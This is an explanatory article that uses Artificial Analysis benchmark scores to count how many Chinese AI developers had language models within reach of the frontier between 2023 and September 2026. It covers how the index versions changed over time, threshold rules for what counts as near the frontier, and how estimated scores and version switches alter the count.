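# How many Chinese AI developers have models near the frontier

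## How Artificial Analysis scores models, and what counts as near the frontier

A language model is an AI system that reads and writes text, like those behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. US companies have led the field since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Chinese companies have trailed them by varying amounts. The frontier at any date is the best model released by then. The number of Chinese developers near the frontier is a separate question from how far behind the best one is, because an industry with one strong lab is quite different from an industry with ten. Counting them requires a way to score models and a threshold for how close to the frontier a model must be.

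The scores here come from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company founded by Micah Hill-Smith and George Cameron. It runs language models through a fixed set of tests and combines the results into one number, the Intelligence Index. The scores are free to read on its website, whose home page, *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, covered 644 models in September 2026.

Artificial Analysis' *State of AI Q3 2025* (2025) lists subscriptions from $3,000 a quarter, which include full reports, data access and workshops. The company also sells custom benchmarking and "launch support", which gives a developer with a new model performance metrics, brand assets and independent validation. It names leading AI labs among its subscribers, so it probably takes money from some of the firms it ranks. The AI researcher Andrew Ng is an investor, according to a disclosure in *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence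 Index*, an article in his newsletter. None of this is evidence that anyone has tilted a score, but it is a reason to rely more on the published scores than on the descriptions that accompany them.

The quarterly State of AI reports cover the industry, language models, image and video generation, speech, and AI chips. Each has a free highlights edition and a longer one for subscribers. The China reports are separate. The first, Artificial Analysis' *State of AI* (2025) for the first quarter, charts US and Chinese scores over time, profiles twelve Chinese developers and explains the US export controls on AI chips. The second-quarter China edition, Artificial Analysis' *State of AI* (2025), updates the scores and profiles and adds comparisons of image and video models. The company offers only the May 2025 highlights free and limits the full China report to subscribers, according to its list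 of publications, Artificial Analysis' *Insights*. The year-end edition, Artificial Analysis' *State of AI* (2025), still lists a China report among the subscription's benefits. No later China edition has turned up in public as of early December 2026, so a count for any date after May 2025 has to use the general reports and the website's scores.

### How the index works

The index is an average. If a model scores *s₁*, *s₂* and so on across the tests, its index score is

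*I = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ*,

where the weights *w* add up to 1. The index of early 2025 was a plain average, with the same weight on every test. Version 4.0, of January 2026, gave a quarter of the total to each of four categories: agents, coding, scientific reasoning and general ability. (An agent, in this sense, is a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a command line.) In June 2026, with version 4.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) set weights test by test, from 20 per cent for a test of office work called GDPval-AA down to 4 per cent for avoiding invented facts. Under those weights a model that gains ten points on GDPval-AA gains two on the index. The same gain on CritPt, a set of physics problems with a weight of 6 per cent, is worth 0.6.

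The method for measuring *s* depends on the test. Many tests have answers that a program can check, and the score is the share of tasks the model gets right on its first attempt. For short written answers, a second language model judges whether the response matches the reference. GDPval-AA tasks have no single right answer, so judges compare two models' work without knowing which model produced which. Artificial Analysis turns the wins and losses into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which the difference between two ratings predicts who wins. It fixes each rating at the time of the test, so adding new models doesn't change older scores.

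A model rarely gives the same answer twice, which makes a single run noisy. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists one to five runs per test, and most of the tests run only once have hundreds or thousands of questions. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reports that the company estimates a 95 per cent confidence interval of less than ±1 per cent for the index, based on experiments with more than ten repeats on certain models. If that means one index point, the interval on the difference between two models is about ±1.4 points (the square root of two, assuming independent errors), so labs 10 and 11 points behind the leader are hard to tell apart.

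That margin covers only the noise from rerunning the same tests, not the larger uncertainty over whether these are the right tests. For example, the suite is in English and almost entirely text, and a developer that tuned its model mainly for Chinese users would get no credit for that work.

### From exam questions to office work

The index's contents have changed often. Its predecessor, the Quality Index in Artificial Analysis' *AI Review 2024 Highlights* (2024), averaged scores on the same four tests as the first China report.

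| Version | Date | Tests | Contents or changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-test index | December 2024 | 4 | MMLU, GPQA Diamond, MATH-500, HumanEval |
| 2 | February 2025 | 7 | MMLU-Pro replaces MMLU; HumanEval out; Humanity's Last Exam, LiveCodeBench, SciCode and AIME in |
| 3.0 | By autumn 2025 | 10 | MATH-500 out; IFBench, AA-LCR, Terminal-Bench Hard and τ²-Bench Telecom in |
| 4.0 | January 2026 | 10 | MMLU-Pro, AIME and LiveCodeBench out; GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience and CritPt in |
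| 4.1 | June 2026 | 9 | IFBench out; harder versions of three agent tests |
| 4.2 | 4 September 2026 | 10 | GPQA Diamond out; AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf in |
| 4.3 | 7 September 2026 | 10 | Harder Terminal-Bench; AutomationBench-AA replaces the τ-Bench test |

The first four tests resemble exams, with multiple-choice questions across many subjects, graduate-level science, competition mathematics and short programming exercises. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI Q1 2025* (2025) dates the seven-test version to February 2025. That version kept the exam format but had harder questions. Version 3 introduced tests of agents, using command-line tasks and simulated customer service for a telecoms company.

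Version 4.0 added three tests. GDPval-AA measures how well models produce the documents, slides and spreadsheets that people in 44 occupations make at work. AA-Omniscience has 6,000 factual questions and penalises a wrong guess more than an admission of ignorance. CritPt has 71 unpublished physics research problems, and the best model scored 11.5 per cent at launch.

Tests are usually dropped because of saturation. Once every leading model scores above 90 per cent, a test can no longer separate them. Developers may also train for tests whose questions are public. To make this harder, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 40 per cent in version 4.2, then raised it to 45 per cent in version 4.3. It released a rebuilt version 5 in October 2026, alongside a separate Progress Index that estimates general ability statistically across the company's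 tests.

Scores from different versions of the index therefore aren't directly comparable. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, scored 89 on the four-test index and 60 on the seven-test one. The top score fell from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 replaced version 3, even though no model had got worse.

A fixed conversion cannot make scores from different versions comparable, because a new version does not lower every model's score equally. In 2026, under version 4.1, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro, from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, scored 42. Three months later, under version 4.3, the same two models scored 50 and 26. The gap had grown from 18 points to 24, and MiMo's score had dropped from 70 per cent of Claude's to 52 per cent, although neither model had changed. A new version can also reverse the order of two models. In its first China report, Artificial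 Analysis gave 82 to Step-2, a model from the start-up StepFun, and 79 to DeepSeek's V3 of December 2024. On the seven-test index in the second report, they scored 44 and 46. A count of labs near the frontier therefore has to compare each lab with the leader under the same version and on the same date.

### The nine developers

The second China report sorts its twelve main developers into five "big tech" companies and seven start-ups. Nine matter most for the count. The last column gives only each developer's general practice on releasing weights, the trained parameters that let anyone download and run a model, because policies differ from model to model.

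| Developer | Type of company | Model family | Open-weight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Start-up, out of the trading firm High-Flyer | DeepSeek V and R | Yes |
| Alibaba | Big tech: e-commerce, cloud | Qwen | Mostly |
| Moonshot AI | Start-up | Kimi | Yes, since Kimi K2 (July 2025) |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Start-up, out of Tsinghua University | GLM | Mostly |
| MiniMax | Start-up | MiniMax | Mostly |
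| ByteDance | Big tech: owner of TikTok | Doubao, Seed | Mostly not |
| StepFun | Start-up | Step | Some models |
| Tencent | Big tech: owner of WeChat | Hunyuan | Some models |
| Baidu | Big tech: search | ERNIE | Mostly not |

The other three are Huawei, whose main Pangu model had no published benchmarks or international access point in May 2025; Baichuan, which had turned towards medicine; and 01.AI, which was working with Alibaba on models for industry. The count should still include any Chinese developer whose score qualifies, even if it is not among the nine. Xiaomi, for example, appeared in the same report only as a company "with AI ambitions", but a year later it had one of the stronger open-weight models.

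### Drawing a line

None of the free reports states how close a lab must be to count as near the frontier. In the first China report, Artificial Analysis wrote that several Chinese labs had "demonstrated or claimed frontier-level intelligence", which combines measured results with company announcements. In the general report for the same quarter, it placed only DeepSeek and Alibaba among Chinese labs "near the frontier". In the second China report, it described the big companies as pursuing "frontier-class" models and the start-ups as having "competitive" ones, and wrote that the US lead had fallen to less than three months. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI Q2 2025* (2025) places "a number of AI labs" near the frontier but gives no cut-off.

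The vaguest wording came in autumn 2025, when the founders wrote that over a dozen labs, mostly from China, were "mere months behind". The same report put US models in the top seven places. The year-end edition included four Chinese labs, Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek and MiniMax, in its list of countries and labs with frontier capabilities. Another page of that edition described "a significant gap" between the leading US labs and the next group, and a third page described several South Korean labs as "near-frontier". Stanford researchers counted at least a dozen Chinese institutions with state-of-the-art models, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. Depending on which of the year's documents they read, a reader could conclude that two, four or about twelve Chinese labs were near the frontier.

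A lag in months also doesn't settle whether a model is near the frontier. It measures how long ago the leader had the follower's current score, so three months can mean a small gap in points when the leader is improving slowly, or a large one after several big releases.

Two simple rules can replace the missing threshold. *L* is the score of the best released model and *s* is a lab's best score, both under the same version.

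- Ten-point rule: the lab is near the frontier if *s ≥ L − 10*.
- 80 per cent rule: the lab is near the frontier if *s ≥ 0.8L*.

Suppose the leader scores 70 and a lab's best model scores 58. The lab is 12 points behind, so it fails the ten-point rule, which sets the bar at 60. It has 83 per cent of the leader's score, so it passes the 80 per cent rule, which sets the bar at 56. Any lab whose best model scores between 56 and 60 counts as near the frontier only under the 80 per cent rule.

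Both rules set the same bar when the leader scores 50. The 80 per cent rule is more generous when the leader scores higher than that, and the ten-point rule is more generous when the leader scores lower. The leaders in the mid-2025 reports scored around 70, so the choice of rule could matter a good deal. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.2 led with 50 points when version 4.0 launched, which puts the bar at 40 under both rules.

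Both thresholds are arbitrary, and each relies on an assumption that the index does not fully support. The points threshold assumes that a step from 30 to 40 is equal to a step from 60 to 70. The ratio threshold assumes that zero means no ability at all, which makes some sense for a share of correct answers but much less for an Elo rating. Using both helps because they err in different ways. A lab that passes both is near the frontier on any reasonable reading of these scores, but whether a lab that passes only one counts depends on how "near the frontier" is defined.

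### Estimated scores

Artificial Analysis estimated some of the scores in the China reports instead of running its own tests. An asterisk or footnote marks these scores, which are "based on company claims and comparable results where available". In the first report, twelve of the eighteen Chinese models in the main comparison had estimated scores. So did the top US model, OpenAI's o3, whose score Artificial Analysis estimated by scaling up the measured score of the earlier o1. In the second report, five of the nine developers had an estimated score for their best model: ByteDance, Baidu, Tencent, Moonshot and StepFun.

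Such estimates can be off by more than the index's stated margin. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, got a mean score of 0.55 over 16 runs of one model on one test. Other published scores differed, which Epoch AI attributed to test settings. It adds that testers often do not report the prompt or the temperature (a setting for how random the answers are), so outsiders cannot trace the cause. Developers also choose which results to announce, which probably pushes estimates upwards, though the China reports give no way to check by how much.

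Leaving the estimates out would remove most of the big technology companies from the 2025 count because nobody had independently tested their best models, and a lack of testing is no evidence that the models were weak. The sensible course is to give two counts, one using only measured scores and one that adds the estimates, and to treat the difference between them as unresolved. The problem is mostly confined to the first half of 2025, because the language-model rankings in the general reports for the third quarter and the year end cite only Artificial Analysis's own benchmarking.

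## From 2023 to May 2025: the first Chinese challengers

Artificial Analysis's second China report charts US and Chinese models by release date, and the Chinese models it shows for 2023 come from just two developers. They are Alibaba's Qwen Chat, in three sizes (7, 14 and 72 billion parameters), and DeepSeek's first language model, the 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek LLM, released in November. Both companies were well behind GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. On the four-test index, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-4 a score of 74 and DeepSeek's V2.5, released 21 months later in December 2024, a score of 72. V2.5 was itself much stronger than the 67B model, scoring 35 against 20 on the seven-test index.

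Four start-ups join the line in 2024: 01.AI with Yi-Large, Baichuan with Baichuan 4, Zhipu with GLM-4-Plus and StepFun with Step-2. The evidence for their places on it is weaker. A similar chart in the first China report, a few months earlier, had only Alibaba and DeepSeek on the Chinese line. Some of the scores are also estimates, including the 31 that puts Baichuan 4 ahead of DeepSeek's V2 (23), released the same month. In its commentary, Artificial Analysis credits DeepSeek and Alibaba with most of the progress.

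Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, released in September 2024, scored 77 on the four-test index. That was above the original GPT-4 and one point below GPT-4o, which was then four months old. But OpenAI's o1-preview, released the same month as Qwen2.5, scored 86. China took the lead among open-weight models in November 2024, when Alibaba's QwQ 32B Preview overtook Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

The first date with enough published scores for a count is 16 December 2024, when Artificial Analysis compared 20 leading models. OpenAI's o1 led with a score of 90. Two of the models were Chinese, Qwen2.5 72B with 77 and DeepSeek V2.5 with 72. Neither lab was within ten points of o1, but both had at least 80 per cent of its score, with DeepSeek at exactly 80 per cent.

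The count is higher with an easier threshold. In *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, the programmer Simon Willison listed 18 organisations with a model ranked above the original GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on anonymous answers. Five were Chinese: Alibaba, 01.AI, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Tencent. The original GPT-4 was nearly two years old by then.

### DeepSeek V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3 with open weights on 26 December 2024, ten days after that snapshot. V3 had roughly caught up with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet but was clearly weaker than o1. It scored 79 on the four-test index, one point behind Claude and 11 behind o1. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3* gives similar gaps on a separate capability index, with V3 at 132, Claude at 133 and o1 at 141. V3 ranked fifth of the 87 models Epoch AI was tracking at the time. On the Polyglot coding test, V3 solved 48.5 per cent of the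 tasks, against 45.3 for Claude and 61.7 for o1, according to the newsletter article *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante*.

The difference was mostly due to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had introduced the first ones with o1-preview. DeepSeek released its own, R1, in January 2025. R1 has the same architecture as V3 but received further training by reinforcement learning, in which the model repeatedly attempts problems and a reward signal reinforces its successes. It scored 89 on the four-test index, one point behind o1 and level with OpenAI's smaller o3-mini.

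On the seven-test index, which makes the whole series comparable, Artificial Analysis gives these scores for DeepSeek's best general-purpose models:

| Model | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 67B | November 2023 | 20 |
| DeepSeek V2 | May 2024 | 23 |
| DeepSeek V2.5 | December 2024 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 46 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 60 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | 68 |

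DeepSeek gained 45 of its 48 points in the last twelve months. The final gain, from the January version of R1 to R1-0528, came entirely from further training, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek's R1 leaps over xAI, Meta and Anthropic* (2025). R1-0528 kept the January version's design, with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active at a time. It also generated more reasoning text, producing 99 million tokens (pieces of words) over the whole index, compared with 71 million for the January version.

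The largest gains were 21 points in competition mathematics, 15 in code generation, 10 in graduate-level science and 6 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions across many subjects. In a plain average of seven tests, those four gains add about 7.4 points, nearly all of the rise from 60 to 68. DeepSeek itself reported a gain of 9.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam, according to The Decoder. This is one test of one model, but it shows that a company can claim more progress than an outside tester measures, which matters for the estimated scores below.

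### Early 2025: six labs or eleven

In its first China report, Artificial Analysis counted seven Chinese labs with reasoning models: DeepSeek (R1, 89), Moonshot (Kimi k1.5, 87), StepFun (Step-R-mini, 84), Baichuan (M1-Preview, 83), Zhipu (GLM-Zero-Preview, 81), ByteDance (Doubao 1.5 Pro, 80) and Alibaba (QwQ, 78). These labs had copied a new technique within months of o1-preview. Five of the seven scores are estimates, and QwQ's is an estimate in one table but a measured score on the chart. The second report also lists Doubao 1.5 Pro among the non-reasoning models, which would leave six labs with reasoning models.

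o1 led with a score of 90, so the ten-point rule requires a score of 80. Six labs meet it, which are the seven above except Alibaba, whose best model, the non-reasoning Qwen2.5 Max, scored 79. The 80 per cent rule requires a score of 72, and all eleven Chinese labs with a published score meet it.

Without the estimated scores, only two of the six labs remain, DeepSeek and StepFun. StepFun remains because its older Step-2 had a measured score of 82, equal to that of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the highest-scoring US model without reasoning. Only four of the eleven labs remain, which are DeepSeek, StepFun, Alibaba and MiniMax.

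Some scepticism about the larger numbers is reasonable. They imply that China had twice as many labs near the frontier as the US. In the company's comparison of countries, which covers only selected models, three US labs pass the ten-point rule: OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Four of the Chinese labs, Moonshot, Baichuan, Zhipu and ByteDance, count only if estimated scores are included, and the report contains no measured score for any of them.

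The count also depends on which model is treated as the leader. OpenAI had announced o3 but not released it, and Artificial Analysis estimated its score at 94. Since the frontier here means the best released model, o1 is the right comparison. Using o3 instead, to reflect what US labs could already build, would raise the bars to 84 and 75.2, and only DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun would pass the ten-point rule.

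Under the 80 per cent rule, eight or nine developers qualify, because the report gives two scores for Baidu's Ernie 4.0 Turbo: 73 on the chart and 76 in a table. The lab table below uses 73. Ernie passes with either score when o1 is the leader.

### May 2025: four labs or seven

By the time of the second China report, OpenAI had released o3, which led the seven-test index with a score of 70. A model therefore needed 60 to be within ten points of the leader, or 56 to reach 80 per cent of its score. An asterisk marks an estimated score.

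| Developer | Early 2025 (leader 90) | Rules passed | May 2025 (leader 70) | Rules passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 89 | Both | 68 | Both |
| Moonshot | 87* | Both | 58* | 80 per cent |
| StepFun | 84* | Both | 55* | Neither |
| Baichuan | 83* | Both | 52* | Neither |
| Zhipu | 81* | Both | 56 | 80 per cent |
| ByteDance | 80* | Both | 62* | Both |
| Alibaba | 79 | 80 per cent | 62 | Both |
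| MiniMax | 76 | 80 per cent | 40 | Neither |
| Tencent | 74* | 80 per cent | 59* | 80 per cent |
| Baidu | 73* | 80 per cent | 60* | Both |
| 01.AI | 73* | 80 per cent | 37* | Neither |

Four labs pass the ten-point rule and seven pass the 80 per cent rule. Xiaomi's small MiMo-7B, new to the comparison, passes neither. If only measured scores count, DeepSeek and Alibaba pass both rules, and Zhipu passes only the 80 per cent rule. DeepSeek and Alibaba are also the only two Chinese labs that Artificial Analysis placed near the frontier in its general report for the first quarter.

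| Leader | Ten-point rule | Measured scores only | 80 per cent rule | Measured scores only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 at 90, December 2024 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| o1 at 90, early 2025 | 6 | 2 | 11 | 4 |
| o3 at 94 (estimated, unreleased), early 2025 | 3 | 1 | 8 or 9 | 4 |
| o3 at 70, May 2025 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 |

The jump from December to early 2025 is partly due to the December chart leaving out most Chinese labs. Yi-Lightning, for example, had already been released and would have passed the 80 per cent rule on its estimated score.

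ByteDance is exactly on the ten-point bar in early 2025, and Baidu and Zhipu are exactly on the two bars in May. Moving each bar by one point in either direction gives five to seven labs under the ten-point rule in early 2025. In May, it gives three to five under that rule and six to eight under the 80 per cent rule. A change of one lab between reports therefore means little, but the drop from eleven to seven is too large for this to explain.

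### Why the count fell

Artificial Analysis headlined the second report with the claim that the US lead had shrunk from more than a year to less than three months. The lead shrank over the whole time since ChatGPT, whereas the count fell over roughly four months, so the two trends don't necessarily conflict.

Much of the fall comes from the release of o3. If both reports are measured against o3, the ten-point count rises from three to four, and the 80 per cent count falls only from eight or nine to seven. On the seven-test index, o3 scored eight points above o1, so a lab without a better model fell eight points further behind the leader. Moonshot, Baichuan, MiniMax and 01.AI have the same best model in both reports. Alibaba and Baidu had released better models, Qwen3 and ERNIE X1, which brought them within ten points of the leader.

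The switch to the seven-test index between the two reports also moved the weaker models further down. The models below appear under both versions, so any change in their distance from o1 comes from the new tests or, where marked with an asterisk, from a new estimate.

| Model | Four-test score | Points behind o1 | Seven-test score | Points behind o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 90 | – | 62 | – |
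| DeepSeek R1 (January) | 89 | 1 | 60 | 2 |
| Kimi k1.5 | 87* | 3 | 58* | 4 |
| Baichuan M1 | 83* | 7 | 52* | 10 |
| Step-2 | 82 | 8 | 44 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 79 | 11 | 46 | 16 |
| MiniMax-Text-01 | 76 | 14 | 40 | 22 |
| Yi-Lightning | 73* | 17 | 37* | 25 |

The harder questions separate models that scored similarly on the older, nearly saturated tests, and competition mathematics in particular favours reasoning models. The gap to o1 barely grew for the reasoning models in the table, while it grew by five to ten points for the others.

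This would have removed MiniMax and 01.AI, neither of which had a reasoning model, in May even if OpenAI had never released o3. MiniMax-Text-01 fell from 84 per cent of o1's score to 65 per cent, and Yi-Lightning from 81 to 60, both below the required 80 per cent. StepFun and Baichuan would have passed against o1 but failed against o3. StepFun missed by one point, and its score was an estimate.

On Chatbot Arena, by contrast, the gap between the first and tenth models narrowed from 11.9 per cent to 5.4 per cent in the year to early 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025*. Many of the questions users ask there are probably easy enough for all the leading models to answer well. The number of labs near the frontier on Chatbot Arena could therefore have risen even as labs fell behind on the harder index.

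The lead in months depends only on the best lab in each country. R1-0528 matched the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, first released in March 2025, and was two points behind o3, released in April. That lag of about two months would have been the same if DeepSeek had been the only AI company in China. The next Chinese lab was 3 points behind the leader in the first report (Moonshot, on an estimated score) and 8 points behind in the second (Alibaba, tied with ByteDance's estimated score).

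## From June 2025 to September 2026: new leaders and a smaller gap

In July 2025 Elon Musk's xAI took the lead with Grok 4, which scored 73 on the seven-test index (version 2). That raised the minimum score to 63 under the ten-point rule and 58.4 under the 80 per cent rule. Based on Chinese labs' scores from May, only DeepSeek was still within ten points of the leader, with R1-0528 at 68, down from four labs when o3 led. Artificial Analysis noted that Grok 4 had widened a gap that R1-0528 had just narrowed. By January 2026, new releases had brought five Chinese labs within ten points.

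### The autumn and year-end reports

The report for the third quarter of 2025 used version 3.0 of the index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 led with 68, followed by Grok 4 (65), Claude 4.5 Sonnet (63) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (60). The dozen or more labs that the founders considered only months behind could still trail by many points. The July version of Alibaba's Qwen3 235B scored 57, which was 11 points behind GPT-5, so it passes the 80 per cent rule but not the ten-point rule. Artificial Analysis noted that US models held the top seven places and named only four of the labs pursuing them: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu and the French company Mistral.

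The year-end report is less consistent. Artificial Analysis included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek and MiniMax in its list of frontier labs, but it placed the "significant gap" just below OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. That leaves Google out of the leading group, although its Gemini 3 Pro was only two points behind the leader, GPT-5.2. The third-quarter report had a nearly identical heading with the same three companies, so Artificial Analysis may have reused it without updating the names.

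The scores give both statements some support. On version 4.0, the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored between 48 and 50. DeepSeek V3.2 and Zhipu's GLM-4.7 scored 42 and MiniMax-M2.1 scored 40, so they were visibly behind but within ten points of the leader. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which was released in late January and already appears on one of the report's charts, scored 47.

Alibaba's absence from the list also makes sense, because the preview of its flagship, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, scored only 32 and the full version did not reach 40 until late January, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen 3 Max Thinking Benchmarks and Analysis* (2026). The list of four therefore matches the results of the two counting rules just before that release.

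### Moonshot overtakes DeepSeek

DeepSeek had the best Chinese model for most of the first half of 2025. Moonshot took the lead in November with Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model with a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time. It scored 67 on version 3.0, one point behind GPT-5.

That one-point gap probably made the model look closer to the frontier than it was. In Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2-Thinking* (2025), its best result was 93 per cent on the simulated customer-service test, the highest score the company had measured. But it placed sixth on the command-line test and seventh on scientific coding. It also used 140 million tokens to complete the index, about twice as many as GPT-5. Of the other Chinese models compared, MiniMax-M2 scored 61, and Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3.2-Exp each scored 57. At least two Chinese labs therefore passed the ten-point rule in November,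 and at least four passed the 80 per cent rule.

Kimi K2.5 kept Moonshot ahead of the other Chinese labs in January 2026, with only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google above it. In April, K2.6 scored 54, still on version 4.0 of the index, and Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026) placed Moonshot fourth, behind three US labs tied on 57. Within days, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro also scored 54, DeepSeek released V4 Pro, which scored 52, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 raised the top score to 60.

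The best evidence for a smaller gap comes from this period, because the same version of the index covers both the start and the end of the comparison. On version 4.0, the best open-weight model of spring 2025 was DeepSeek's March release of V3, which scored 22 points, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 35. A year later, K2.6 and MiMo scored 54 and GPT-5.5 scored 60. The gap had fallen from 13 points to 6, and the best open-weight score had risen from 63 to 90 per cent of the leader's.

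The gap was wider on the hardest tests. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gives these results for the three Chinese models (K2.6, MiMo and V4 Pro) and GPT-5.5:

| Test | Three Chinese models | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 34–36% | 44% |
| CritPt (research physics) | 4–12% | 27% |
| Terminal-Bench Hard (command line) | 43–46% | 61% |
| AA-Omniscience (facts, with a penalty for wrong guesses) | −10 to +6 | +20 |

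An index that gave these tests more weight would show a larger gap, and the versions released from June onwards did show one.

### The count at three dates

Artificial Analysis's own articles give scores for January and September 2026, but none covers every lab in spring. For spring, the Chinese website lmlearning.cn has *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), a copy of the version 4.0 ranking with 201 entries, dated 31 May. A few of its model names look wrong (it lists an experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash at 41 points), but its scores for K2.6, MiMo and DeepSeek V4 Pro match those Artificial Analysis published in April.

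| Developer | January (v4.0, leader 50) | Rules passed | 31 May (v4.0, leader 61) | Rules passed | September (v4.3, leader 53) | Rules passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 47 | Both | 54 | Both | 44 | Both |
| Zhipu | 42 | Both | 51 | Both | 44 | Both |
| DeepSeek | 42 | Both | 52 | Both | 36 | Neither |
| Alibaba | 40 | Both | 57 | Both | 40 (open-weight model only) | Unresolved |
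| MiniMax | 40 | Both | 50 | 80 per cent | Not found | – |
| Xiaomi | Not found | – | 54 | Both | 26 | Neither |
| StepFun | Not found | – | 38 | Neither | 44 | Both |
| Tencent | Not found | – | 42 | Neither | Not found | – |
| ByteDance | Not found | – | 34 | Neither | Not found | – |
| Baidu | Not found | – | 29 | Neither | Not found | – |
| Meituan | Not found | – | 24 | Neither | Not found | – |

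The missing January scores probably wouldn't add many labs to the count. StepFun, ByteDance and Baidu were still below January's bar of 40 at the end of May, under the same version, so they almost certainly missed it in January too. That is less certain for Tencent and Xiaomi.

January's count of five depends on whether GPT-5.2 scored 50 or 51. The Decoder reported 50, which puts Alibaba and MiniMax exactly on the bar. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from Andrew Ng's newsletter, reports 51. At 51, both labs drop out under both rules, leaving three.

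Rounding also matters in spring. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) lists scores to one decimal place for 7 June, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 61.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 51.5, so DeepSeek met the ten-point rule by 0.1 points. Zhipu's GLM-5.1 needed 51.4 and probably fell just short, with a rounded score of 51. MiniMax had released M3 by then, and it passed with 54.7. The ten-point count was therefore about five throughout this period, although the labs included changed from week to week.

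In September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for the lead with 53 points. The two rules set bars of 43 and 42.4, so the choice between them hardly mattered. Three Chinese labs passed both, with 44 points each. Two were Zhipu with GLM-5.3 and Moonshot with Kimi K3, according to Artificial Analysis. The third was StepFun, whose best model had only 19 points until the company released Step 5 Preview, as listed in late September on Artificial Analysis' *StepFun* page.

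Alibaba could be a fourth. Its best open-weight model scored 40, but its closed flagship, Qwen3.8 Max, has no published score under version 4.3. In August, Qwen3.8 Max was one point behind Kimi K3 on the previous version. With the same gap on version 4.3, it would have scored about 43, right at the threshold. Any additional Chinese lab would also need a closed model to qualify, because the fifth-best open-weight score was DeepSeek's 36, which is below the threshold.

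| Date | Version | Leader | Best Chinese model | Gap in points | Ten-point rule | 80 per cent rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 3.0 | GPT-5, 68 | Kimi K2 Thinking, 67 | 1 | At least 2 | At least 4 |
| January 2026 | 4.0 | GPT-5.2, 50 | Kimi K2.5, 47 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 31 May 2026 | 4.0 | Claude Opus 4.8, 61 | Qwen3.7 Max, 57 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| July 2026 | 4.1 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | Kimi K3, 57 | 3 | 2 | At least 2 |
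| September 2026 | 4.3 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, 53 | GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Step 5 Preview, 44 | 9 | 3 or 4 | 3 or 4 |

The September count is fragile because all three labs have the same score. If the leader had scored 55, the ten-point bar would have been 45, and no Chinese lab with a known score would have passed. All three would still have had exactly 80 per cent of the leader's score.

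### Why the count fell after May

Between the end of May and July, the ten-point count dropped from five to two while the gap to the best Chinese model stayed about the same. Most of the drop came from version 4.1, which Artificial Analysis introduced in June. Several models have scores under more than one version:

| Model | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61 | 56 | – |
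| Qwen3.7 Max | 57 | 46 | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 44 | – |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 54 | 42 | 26 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52 | 44 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 60 | 50 |
| Kimi K3 | – | 57 | 44 |

Claude Opus 4.8 lost five points in the switch from version 4.0 to version 4.1, and the four Chinese models lost between eight and twelve. Measured against Opus 4.8, all four pass both rules under version 4.0. Under version 4.1, the bars are 46 and 44.8, and only Alibaba's model passes, exactly on the ten-point bar. The other three labs drop out because of the version change alone.

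The new version put more weight on long office tasks. GDPval-AA now counted for more than any other test, and Artificial Analysis (2026) let models take up to 250 steps per task instead of 100. Kimi K2.6 had an Elo rating of 1190 on the revised test, against 1600 for Claude Opus 4.8.

Chinese labs caught up on this test quickly. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July with a rating of 1668 and an overall score of 57, third in the world. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as K2.6, and Artificial Analysis (2026) put its cost per task at about half that of Claude Opus 4.8. K3 answered more factual questions correctly than K2.6, but it also guessed more often. On questions it couldn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 51 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for K2.6. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026)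 said on launch day that early benchmarks might overstate the model's reliability in everyday work.

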